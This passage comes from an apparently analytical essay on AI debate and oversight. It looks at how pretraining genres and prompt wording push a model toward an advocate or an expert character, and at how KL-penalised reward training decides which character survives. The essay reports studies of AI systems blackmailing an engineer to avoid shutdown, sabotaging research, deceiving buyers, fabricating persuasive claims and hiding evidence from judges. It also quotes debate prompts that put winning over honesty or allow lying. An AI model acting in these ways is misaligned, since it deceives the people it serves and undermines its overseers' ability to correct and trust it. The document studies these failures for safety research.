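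Opinion text also improved mixtures. Myntti and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of instructions, descriptions and pages that combine instruction with information, and another on a mixture in which opinion made up a quarter. The model trained with opinion did much better, although its mixture contained less explanatory text, and it also beat a model trained on FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus. It gained a lot on a benchmark of everyday knowledge, perhaps because reviewers and bloggers state ordinary reasons that reference works omit.

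A developer who deleted all argument to weaken the advocate character might therefore get a less capable model. Deleting advertising seems likely to harm capability less, but Myntti and colleagues did not test this directly, since none of their hand-built mixtures contained persuasion text. A register that produces a weak model when used alone might still be useful in small amounts. The results also do not show which kinds of opinion text helped.

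The benchmarks also don't measure honesty. They are multiple-choice tests of skills such as answering science questions, working out what pronouns refer to and knowing how to handle physical objects. A model could do well on all of them and still answer a question about magnesium the way a salesman would, and the persuasion model's poor scores are not evidence that it was deceptive.

### Adding characters instead of deleting them

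The AI characters in training text allow a more direct test, because researchers can add or remove documents about them and then see how a model behaves as an AI. Such documents may already influence models. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this particular goal.

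In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed text about AI and about hostile machines such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.3% of the main corpus. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including research papers, news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems face a tempting choice. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

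The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the rest.

| Training text | Bad option chosen, scenarios with matching documents (%) | Bad option chosen, held-back scenarios (%) |
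|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents on badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents on well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI. One likely reason is that the added documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, while the filtered model had seen hardly any AI face such a choice. Results on the held-back scenarios suggest that the model trained on the added documents did more than memorise answers. These scenarios come from textbooks rather than sources such as blog posts and podcasts, but they cover the same kinds of risk as the others, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets. A model that had only learned to prefer the responsible-sounding option would also do well on them.

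The bad examples had little effect. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% may mean only that the model had no strong expectation of how an AI behaves. The first row therefore doesn't show that web text makes a model play a villain nearly half the time.

Surprisingly, the good documents changed most of the answers even though they made up only 1% of the text, far less than the existing discussion of AI. They closely fit a prompt about an AI facing a hard choice, so the character they describe was probably very salient there. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only at the end of base-model training, using about a tenth as many tokens, the model ended up within two percentage points of the one trained on them throughout, even after post-training.

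The advantage of good examples survived post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. But the model trained with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, a model trained on very little advocacy might be harder to train away from advocacy, because it would have a poor representation of what to avoid.

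These results come from one training run per condition. Models trained on the good documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks, and the model trained on them throughout fell from 66% to 55% on one test of physical reasoning. The good documents also did not protect models against the broad misalignment that follows from narrow training on unsafe data.

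Tice and colleagues changed what the text described, not how many advocates or experts wrote it. A similar experiment for debate might add reports and stories in which AI debaters concede a point when their opponents are right. Their results suggest this is worth trying, but they tested models on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than conceding a point during an argument.

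### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used similar documents on Anthropic's own models. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because safety training had covered mostly ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

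They therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. With a large, well-made set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories were not about blackmail, and many followed an AI through a difficult conversation and narrated its thinking. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether this narration matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

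Other experiments suggest that reasons do matter. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists temptations much like those in the test, and the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the AI faces no temptations itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the transcripts with explained values. The quality of the answers made a large difference. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer against the constitution, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

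If expert characters work the same way, a collection of correct answers may strengthen them less than examples in which someone explains why a summary should include a trial that weakens its conclusion. This is because an advocate can give correct answers too.

The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reward training, but that training also encouraged harmless behaviour, as the documents did. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward where the training environment encourages it. A reward is faulty in this way when it comes from a judge who can be fooled.

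Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging about character training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement in a statement of research priorities, not the result of one experiment, but Lindsey co-wrote the persona selection model and works at the company that trains Claude.

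Some results from Kutasov and colleagues are consistent with this. Training on scenarios close to the blackmail test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmails, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader kind. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and "what do you think". The good character was still partly tied to the name Claude, which is missing from a prompt that calls the model "Debater A".

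## Do debate prompts call up competitive debating more than expert explanation?

A debate prompt usually gives a base model several clues to what kind of document it is continuing: an assigned side, an opponent, a fixed number of rounds, a judge and a winner. These are routine in competitive debating but normally absent from a page explaining how vaccines work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that competitive argument makes up 1% of the text and expert explanation 20%, and that the cues in a debate prompt are 180 times as likely in competitive argument. The formula for the odds between two characters then gives

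odds of advocate to expert = (1 ÷ 20) × 180 = 9 to 1

If these were the only two options, the model would write as the advocate 90% of the time with the cues and about 5% of the time without them.

A figure like 180 is easy to overestimate because the cues overlap. Suppose an assigned side is 6 times as likely in competitive argument as in expert explanation, an opponent is 3 times as likely, and a judge who picks a winner is 10 times as likely. Multiplying these gives 180, but that is correct only if the cues are independent within each kind of text. Almost any text that assigns someone a side also has an opponent, so the opponent adds little once the side is known. Leaving out the opponent gives 60, and the odds fall to 3 to 1.

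An instruction to concede errors shifts the odds towards the expert. Suppose that "if your opponent finds a real mistake, admit it" is 30 times as likely in expert text, which includes marking guides and advice to reviewers, as in advocate text. The odds of advocate to expert then fall from 9:1 to 3:10, and the advocate's probability falls from 90% to 23%. The instruction has to be more than nine times as likely in expert text to make the expert more likely than the advocate. It might not be, because people tend to remind others to be honest when those others have a reason to lie, as witnesses and salesmen sometimes do. A debating coach might also recommend conceding a small point to look reasonable.

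This treats the instruction only as a clue to the genre. A model trained to follow instructions may also do what the instruction asks, whichever character it is writing as.

### Genres with similar cues

Competitive debating is not the only kind of writing with two sides and someone to decide between them.

| Genre | Who chooses the side | Who decides | Usual practice on conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
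| School and university debating | The organisers, often by lot | A judge, who names a winner | Debaters give up minor points at most |
| Courtroom argument | The client | A judge or jury | Lawyers defend the client's case but must not knowingly mislead the court |
| Forum quarrels | The writer | Nobody, or other readers' votes | People often stop replying instead of conceding |
| Academic disputation | The rules of the exercise | A presiding master | The defender grants or denies each premise in turn |
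| Peer review | Authors defend their own work, and reviewers have no set side | An editor | Authors often accept criticism and revise |

In the two academic genres, speakers face opponents and a judge but can still concede points. In a medieval disputation, a student defended a thesis against objections, and it was normal to grant a sound premise. Courtroom rules discourage invented evidence but allow a one-sided case, so a model writing as a lawyer might fabricate less than one writing as a forum poster, though both would argue for one side.

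The genre that a debate prompt most resembles depends on the debate format. Two players defending opposite answers look like a debating match. A player who proposes a solution, a critic who examines it and a judge who rules on it look more like an author, a reviewer and an editor, and experts write much of that kind of text. The critic might therefore start out with more weight on the expert character than a debater would, as long as the prompt doesn't describe the exchange as a contest.

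Recent training text may also include debates between language models, since researchers publish their prompts and transcripts. These debates could be the closest match to a prompt that asks a model to debate. The debaters in them are chatbots imitating a scholarly style, so the character that the prompt calls up might not resemble a human debater much.

### What competitive debaters write

*OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) collects the evidence that American school and college debaters prepared for tournaments between 2014 and 2022. It has 4.8 million entries, of which 3.5 million have full text, averaging 5,270 characters. Removing near-copies leaves about 756,000 entries. If the average length stays the same, these contain roughly a billion tokens, compared with the 416 billion tokens of opinion in the English part of HPLT v2.

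It is unclear how much of this material gets into pretraining corpora. Roush and colleagues recommend the version without duplicates for pretraining, and anyone can download it. But debaters store their evidence as Word files, which a corpus built from web pages could easily miss. Political debate is easier to find in pretraining corpora. The Pile includes the proceedings of the European Parliament, but no judge names a winner in those debates.

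Most of the words in the collection come from sources that debaters quote. Each piece of evidence, called a card, is a passage from a source such as a research paper or a news report, under a short summary called a tag. One tag reads "Capitalist accumulation is unsustainable, causes extinction and planetary immiseration", and the article below it is by a sociology professor. Roush and colleagues describe the tags as biased and note that debaters often write the tag first, then look for evidence that fits it.

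A debate card puts an advocate's claim above text that an expert may have written. A model trained on cards could learn to quote real experts accurately in support of a conclusion it had already chosen. Debaters also highlight the parts of a card they will read aloud. Converting the file to plain text would remove the highlighting, so the model would not learn which passages the debater skipped.

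Debaters do check whether a quoted passage supports the claim it is cited for and whether its author is credible. In policy debate, which supplies more than half the collection, evidence matters more than delivery. But the quantity of evidence matters too. Roush and Balaji (2020) report in *DebateSum* that most serious competitors read at extreme speed because it gives them an advantage. Student parliamentary debating uses no prepared evidence, so its speeches would teach a model a different way of arguing.

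Piling up claims, a habit a model could pick up from debaters, also seems to persuade people outside tournaments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, apparently whether or not the claims were accurate. Claim density also predicted persuasiveness among human persuaders. The reason is not clear from the data. Each extra claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain an argument that suits the listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

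### How researchers word debate prompts

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models defended different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. The prompt describes the model as "an expert debater", assigns it an answer and makes persuading the judge its goal. It also lists what wins and loses points. This prompt contains all the cues in the invented example.

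The same prompt asks for "a scholarly yet assertive tone" and evidence-based analysis, and a program checks whether each quotation appears in the story. The debater therefore has an advocate's goal but is asked to write like an expert. Khan and colleagues ask the judge for the same tone.

The prompt for debates in which the judge can ask questions includes the advice that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The prompt for a consultant, who argues for one answer without an opponent, includes it too, but the prompt for ordinary debates does not. Consultants also have to begin their private reasoning by restating their position and why it is important not to concede. A careful teacher would rarely be given either instruction, so both should make the model more likely to write as an advocate.

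*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver, Alice, who chooses her own answer to a mathematics question, and a critic, Bob. Under the default prompt, Bob is an "Honest Broker" whose first duty is to the truth and who must confirm the solution if it is correct. Under an alternative prompt, he must give the strongest evidence against the solution. If he finds no error, he should tell the judge which part to check most carefully, without suggesting that the solution is right. Under a third prompt, written as a stress test, he must try to bring about the wrong verdict and may lie.

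The Honest Broker prompt strongly instructs Bob to concede, but it keeps most of the cues for debating. Bob is still in a debate with an opponent and a judge. The prompt also includes a warning that misleading the judge would be a failure of his role, which people say to someone they suspect might do it. It's hard to guess whether a base model would lean towards the reviewer or the debater overall. A post-trained model may be influenced more by the instructions.

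Other researchers leave out some of the cues or change the vocabulary. The plan in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* is to assign each debater an answer without imposing rules of argument, in the expectation that norms will emerge as the debaters and the judge learn. The prompt in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses terms from game theory, describing a "Sender" whose utility is highest when a "Receiver" believes the assigned claim. The pretraining documents closest to this prompt are probably economics papers, which discuss persuaders in the abstract and are rarely written from a persuader's point of view. The prompt also has the model give its opinion separately from its argument, so a researcher could check whether the two differ.

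In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let models choose which answer to defend instead of assigning them one. In this setup, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debates than from a single consultant. This result compares debate with consultancy, not chosen sides with assigned ones, so it does not show whether assigning a side makes a model argue more like an advocate.

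### What a change of role does

Several experiments change a model's role without reward training. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked five models to paraphrase short texts that already used persuasive language, such as clickbait and lines from political debates. The researchers scored the results with a model trained on human comparisons of 2,697 pairs of texts. With the standard system prompt, which calls the model a helpful assistant, all five made the texts less persuasive on average.

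Pauli and colleagues then gave Llama 3 other roles and kept the request the same. As a tabloid journalist, it typically made the texts more persuasive, and it used much more persuasive language than as a journalist for a scientific magazine. When it played right-wing politicians, it used more persuasive language the more extreme the politician was, and it toned the texts down on average only for the centre-right one. A few words about the speaker changed the style of the texts, even though the task had nothing to do with persuading anyone. The study measured style but not accuracy.

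Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did check accuracy. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to models that tried to change their minds about political issues. Each model followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or giving as many facts as possible. The instruction to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

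Asking for facts also made the models' claims less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other prompts and 62% under this one. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The prompt sounds like a request to an expert, but the model still had the goal of persuading, and that goal seems to have mattered more than the wording.

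A simpler explanation is that a model prompted for many facts may run out of those it can state reliably and produce less reliable ones, even if its character has not changed. Under the facts prompt, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. At 62% accuracy, 25 claims include about 15 true ones and 10 false ones, while 10 claims at 78% accuracy include about 8 true and 2 false. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion prompts only with each other. Testing a prompt that asks for 25 facts about the same issue, with nobody to persuade, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

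The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary facts prompt, and did not make the model significantly more persuasive. The instruction seems to have changed Llama's behaviour less than telling GPT-4o to use facts changed GPT-4o's. This may be because Llama's post-training made it reluctant to lie, or because it was already making most of these errors without being told to.

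*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) studied a different kind of dishonesty, in selling. A model playing a salesperson knew a product's benefits and drawbacks, and a buyer who had heard a rumour about one drawback asked about it for three rounds. One judge compared the salesperson's answers with the facts. Another, who didn't have the facts, gave a sales score by rating the product from the conversation alone. More honest salespeople got worse sales scores. An advocate faces the same incentive to be dishonest, but the result does not show how honest the same model would be as a product tester.

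In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), Qwen3-32B played a seller of counterfeit fashion under a system prompt that did not ask for any falsehood. The model planned to praise the materials and craftsmanship and to imply, without stating, that the goods were genuine. This is close to the copywriter who writes only true sentences. But it is one transcript, and the model that checked it for deception judged that the user had in effect asked for the counterfeits to pass as authentic.

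Models can also omit evidence under debate-like prompts. In the study by Khan and colleagues, when human judges wrongly believed a consultant, it was most often (74% of cases) because they could not get the key evidence out of it. These consultants often chose quotations that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would disprove it. Selection contributed to this as well as the prompt, because each argument was the one that a model judge found most persuasive out of 16 attempts. Even so, the model must have been able to write selectively before any reward training for debate.

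A description of the judge may also have an effect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* gave models a judge with a particular outlook and let them choose which position to defend. They tended to choose the position that matched the judge's outlook rather than their own earlier answers. The copywriter, unlike the sleep researcher, also changes claims to suit the audience. But the models were more persuasive when they defended their prior beliefs, so matching the judge's outlook was not necessarily the best way to win.

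### An assistant acting a part

The 9-to-1 calculation applies to a base model, but most debate experiments use post-trained models. One could object that these always answer as their usual assistant, which plays a debater on request. If so, how common debate speeches are in the corpus might matter little.

The best evidence on this question is how badly some models play a competitive debater. Khan and colleagues report that their debaters often conceded when defending a wrong answer, even when explicitly told not to. They attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. When they gave the debater on the wrong side tips on how to deceive, judges became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was incorrect, which an experienced competitive debater would not do.

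Kenton and colleagues saw something similar at the start of training when they told Alice to deceive the judge with a wrong answer. Her mistakes were often careless, and she sometimes revealed the deception with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Bob also conceded often early in training, but this is weaker evidence because his default prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions.

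Extra debate cues did little to help models win in tests by Khan and colleagues. With eight transcripts of earlier debates in the prompt, winners marked, Claude 2.1 won only slightly more often. With 32, it won less often than with none. If the prompt's genre determined which character the model adopted, whole debates should have been among the strongest cues. Removing the judge's scoring criteria also made little difference to Claude 2.1 and none to GPT-4-Turbo. But the rest of the prompt already described a debate, so these cues may have added little new information, and win rate is only an indirect sign of character.

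Khan and colleagues had more success with a message, written as if by the model, confirming that it would argue for its assigned answer. The message reduced Claude 2.1's concessions and noticeably improved its results, but had a smaller effect on GPT-4-Turbo. A base model would treat such a message as direct evidence about the speaker. Claude 2.1 seems to have done something similar, though it may only have been keeping its output consistent with the promise.

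A small student project, *AI debate stability* (2024), found that GPT-4 also undermined its assigned answer by default on abstract algebra questions. The student replaced the debate prompt with a series of requests for GPT-4 to answer the question honestly, list mistakes that could lead to the wrong answer, and write a solution containing one of them, in the style of a confident student. Concessions almost disappeared. The system prompt still called GPT-4 a helpful assistant, but the model now had a task that a teacher might give it, and it no longer had to deceive anyone.

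This result fits with an assistant acting a part, but it also shows that the choice of genre affects how it plays the part. GPT-4 was able to write convincing wrong solutions, but it did so reliably only when the prompt resembled a classroom exercise. Llama 3's persuasiveness depended on which kind of journalist it was playing. To play a debater, an assistant also has to know how debaters behave, and it presumably learns much of this from text by and about them. The corpus could therefore influence how the assistant plays the part even if it has little influence on whether the assistant stops playing it.

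For a post-trained model, the calculation probably needs a third character, the assistant, with a large starting weight that doesn't come from the corpus shares. The experiments that found frequent concessions mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, and later models may well be better at staying in role. An assistant that never slips out of its role would be much harder to distinguish from an advocate.

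### A direct test of the shift

These experiments measure persuasive language, accuracy, sales, wins or concessions. The calculation requires comparing the genre of a model's answers under a debate prompt with the genre of its answers when asked to explain the same thing, and none of the experiments does this.

A suitable test would use a base model and its post-trained version, preferably with a public training corpus, such as OLMo 3. Each question would have a debate prompt, a peer-review prompt and an explanation prompt that contain the same evidence and ask for answers of the same length. For the base model, each prompt would need to be the opening of a document, such as a debate transcript or a referee's report, because the model has not learned to follow instructions. Adding the debate features (an assigned side, an opponent, rounds, a judge and a winner) separately and in combination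 would show how much each contributes and how far their effects overlap.

The researchers would then sample many answers under each prompt and estimate the odds of advocate to expert. If both prompts have the same two characters to choose between, the corpus shares cancel out:

odds on the debate prompt ÷ odds on the explanation prompt = how strongly the debate cues favour the advocate ÷ how strongly the explanation cues do

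For example, if the odds of competitive debating over expert explanation were 3 to 1 on the debate prompt and 1 to 19 on the explanation prompt, switching from the explanation prompt to the debate prompt would have multiplied them by 57. We could calculate this factor without knowing exactly how much debating the corpus contains.

The difficult part is sorting the answers into competitive debating and expert explanation. A register classifier like the one behind the HPLT v2 labels could separate opinion from description if researchers first removed the prompt and words such as "my opponent". But it would probably misclassify advocacy in a scholarly tone as expert explanation. A better check would be to give the model evidence for and against its answer and count how often it mentions the evidence against.

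Concession rates would help too, if the researchers measure them for both right and wrong answers. They could show the model a decisive objection to a wrong answer and a bad objection to a right one. An expert should concede only to the first. An advocate would rarely concede to either, and an assistant eager to agree might concede to both. Counting only the concessions on wrong answers would make the eager assistant look like an expert.

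A model's internal features could show a difference that isn't visible in its words. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) has a useful design for testing this. It gives a model the same prewritten answer about a T-shirt in two contexts. In one, the shirt contains no cotton and the answer is honest. In the other, the shirt is cotton, the buyer is allergic, and the salesperson gets a reward for a sale. Since the answer is identical, any difference in the model's internal state while it processes the answer must come from the context.

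Researchers could do the same with one paragraph about magnesium, placing it in a debate, a review and a textbook and scoring it with a probe trained on known advocates and experts. They would also need a context that is about a debate but not part of one, such as a newspaper report of a school tournament, because the probe might otherwise respond only to the subject of debating. If the probe's score and the concession rates changed a lot between prompts in the base model but hardly at all in the post-trained one, this would support the idea that the assistant is only acting.

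## How does a character's starting weight affect what reward training reaches?

Suppose a model given a debate prompt writes as the advocate nine times in ten and as the expert once in ten, as in the invented example of the debate cues. If a judge who slightly prefers the expert then supplies the reward, the trained model could end up writing mostly as either character. The outcome depends on how strongly training penalizes change from the starting model, how the judge's scores are spread and, if there is no penalty, how long training runs.

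The simplest way to work this out is to treat the starting model as a mixture. It picks a character according to the starting weights, then writes a whole answer as that character would:

probability of an answer = 0.9 × (probability that the advocate writes it) + 0.1 × (probability that the expert writes it)

The network doesn't have to make this choice literally. The mixture only has to describe its output.

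### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training on reward alone has an odd best solution. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, a model that maximises its average reward puts all its probability on the one answer that scores highest. The starting weights have no effect on that solution. Many developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model:

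objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

To compute the KL divergence, one takes the log of how many times more probable each answer has become and averages this over the trained model's answers. The number β sets the price of change. The best solution is then

new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

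Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that the distribution in the formula, here called the target, is the only maximum of the objective. The objective can be rewritten as β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence from the target. The first term is fixed, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so only the target maximizes the objective. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman traces how control theorists and then language model researchers rediscovered it.

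Reward training can reach an answer only if the starting model gives it a probability above zero, however high the reward. Fan (2026) states this condition in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward ÷ β) as the evidence. This resembles the persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. But here the only evidence is a judge's approval, and the calculation is the same whether or not the judge is right.

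Adding up the formula over all of a character's answers gives a rule for whole characters:

new odds of expert to advocate = old odds × (expert's average exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ advocate's average exp(reward ÷ β))

Both averages are over the answers that the character wrote before training. Suppose every expert answer scores 0.70 and every advocate answer scores 0.60. At β = 0.05, the ratio is exp(0.10 ÷ 0.05), or about 7.4, so the expert's odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9 and its weight rises from 10% to 45%. At β = 0.02, the ratio is about 148, and the expert ends at 94%. If the two scores are swapped, the expert falls to about 1.5% at β = 0.05.

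| β | Expert's final weight if it scores 0.10 more | Expert's final weight if it scores 0.10 less | Lead in reward that the expert needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 6% | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 4% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 1.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.07% | 0.044 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | practically 0 | 0.002 |

The last column is β × ln 9. For a given β, the advocate's head start is equivalent to a fixed amount of reward, which shrinks as β does. If the expert starts at 1% instead of 10%, the break-even gap is β × ln 99, only about twice as large.

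GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the same break-even rule for single answers in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and checked it on a toy problem. One group of answers scored 0.75 and was common at the start, while another scored 1.0 and was rarer. Under the rule, the model's preference should switch at β = 0.132, and the trained model preferred the common answers at 0.15 and the rarer ones at 0.10.

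β is reportedly often set to 0.001. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43, and a gap of about 0.002 is enough to cancel a 9-to-1 head start. If training reached the optimum, even a slight but consistent preference in the judge would decide which character survived.

### Why the spread of scores matters

The rule averages exp(reward ÷ β), not the reward itself, so a character gains extra from rare, very high scores. Suppose the advocate scores 0.50 on 95% of its answers and 1.00 on the other 5%, perhaps because a few of its speeches contain a persuasive made-up statistic. Its average reward is only 0.525, but at β = 0.05 its average exp(reward ÷ β) is about 20 times that of an expert who always scores 0.70, and the expert ends with about half a percent of the weight. Training also changes the advocate, since 99.9% of its answers now come from its original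 top 5%. The same arithmetic would favour an expert who is usually dull but sometimes finds a decisive refutation.

The log of this average is normally called the soft value, as it is in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026). Multiplying it by β gives the constant reward that would have the same effect. If a character's scores follow a bell curve, this constant reward is their mean plus their variance divided by 2β. At β = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore adds 0.10, which would be enough to cancel the expert's lead in the first example.

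A judge who only names a winner makes the spread as wide as possible, and an average reward of 0.70 can then arise in two ways. Each of the expert's answers may have a 70% chance of winning, because the judge is erratic or the opponents vary. Every answer then has an expected reward of 0.70, and the table applies. Alternatively, 70% of the expert's answers may always win and the rest always lose, while 60% of the advocate's always win. When β is small, the winning answers dominate both averages, so the ratio between the characters is only 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.17.

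In that second case the expert goes from 10% to 11.5%, and lowering β further changes nothing. The trained model wins nearly every time, mostly as the advocate. This follows from a more general result by GX-Chen and colleagues, that two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio at any β. They had mathematics in mind, where every correct solution earns 1, but the result applies to any judge who gives the same reward to an honest win and a slick one. With such a judge, a character that starts out much more likely than another stays that way even after perfect training.

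Researchers can estimate these effects before training, for example by sampling a thousand debate answers from the starting model, sorting them by character, scoring them and computing the two averages. The estimate is unreliable at low values of β, because a few top-scoring answers then account for nearly all of the average. Hwang and colleagues do something similar with agents whose weights they can't change. They run several attempts at once, drop the unpromising ones and copy the promising ones, which imitates the model that training would have produced.

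### Training without a penalty

With no penalty, the starting weights don't affect the final optimum, but they do affect how long it takes to get there. The usual model gives each character a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Training then adjusts the logits in small steps to raise average reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that each character's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. The log-odds between two characters therefore change at a rate equal to the difference between their logits' rates.

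If there are only two characters and the expert has probability p, its advantage is (1 − p) × gap and the advocate's is −p × gap. The rate works out as

rate of change of the log-odds = 2 × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

A rare character therefore rises slowly, because the model seldom writes as that character and so seldom gets the reward for it. According to the equation, a character that starts at 1% takes about 8 times as long to reach even odds as one that starts at 10%, and a character that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. Developers stop training at some point, and a character that rises slowly enough will still be rare when they do.

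With three or more characters, a rare one can fall further behind a common one even when it earns the highest reward. Suppose the advocate has a probability of 60% and a reward of 0.60, the expert has 10% and 0.70, and a rambling third character has 30% and 0.30. The average reward is 0.52. Training pushes each character up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The advocate's push is 0.60 × 0.08, or 0.048, and the expert's is 0.10 × 0.18, or 0.018. Both gain on the rambler, but the advocate also gains on the expert. The expert starts to catch up only when the rambler has lost most of its probability.

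Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable even when rewards are equal, which seems too strong. With only two characters that earn the same reward, their equation predicts no change in the odds, though random sampling would still make them drift. When a third character earns less, the more common of two equally rewarded characters does pull further ahead, as they describe.

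Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. They prove that under the simplest reward-training algorithm, the probability of that answer falls almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and that recovery takes exponentially many steps. They call this coverage collapse. It happens even with exact calculations instead of samples, so sampling noise isn't the cause. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect final result is too weak to protect the best answer during training. This is a worst case built for the proof, and most problems may be less severe, but it means that a rising reward curve is no evidence that a rare, better character is becoming more likely.

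Their remedy is to reset the reference, so that the penalty applies to movement away from the latest version of the model instead of the original one. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds by exp(reward gap ÷ β). In the example with β = 0.05 and a gap of 0.10, the expert's weight is 45% after one round, 86% after two and 98% after three. Starting at 1% instead of 10% only about doubles the number of rounds needed to reach even odds, much less than the factor of 8 without a penalty.

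Resetting the reference also removes the protection that a fixed penalty gave. If the judge prefers the advocate, the expert's weight is 1.5% after one round, 0.2% after two and 0.03% after three. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's published training procedures among the practical methods that reset the reference, so readers can't tell from a reported β how far training could move a model unless the developer also reports the resets.

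### Small groups and rare characters

Real training works from samples. In a popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A character that doesn't appear in the group can't gain from the comparison. With eight answers per group, a character with a weight of 10% appears in 57% of groups, and one with a weight of 1% appears in 8%. The 1% character would need groups of 84 answers to reach 57%.

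If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of this for rewards of 0 or 1 as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. With a 10% success rate and groups of eight, this is 43%. When the judge gives finer scores, the model can still learn from a group written entirely by advocates, but it learns only which kind of advocacy the judge scores highest.

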